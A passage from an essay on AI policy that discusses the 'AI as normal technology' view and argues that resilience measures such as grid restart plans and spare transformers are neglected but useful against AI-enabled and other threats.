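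In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop the policy side of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology advances. They want many kinds of defence, of which making AI systems follow human intentions is only one, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today".

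They were announcing a new research organisation that will work on these problems, so they had a reason to stress the neglect. But the British decision against a full food emergency plan and FERC's inaction on links between regional grids suggest that the neglect is real. Resilience also has an advantage over defences designed for AI alone, because a tested restart plan or a store of spare transformers is useful after a storm, a missile attack or a cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved.

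If organisations change slowly, though, they will also be slow to prepare. In about eight months, AI models went from completing a weakly defended simulation to completing a much harder one. Many of the substation improvements planned under FERC's 2014 order were still pending four years later.
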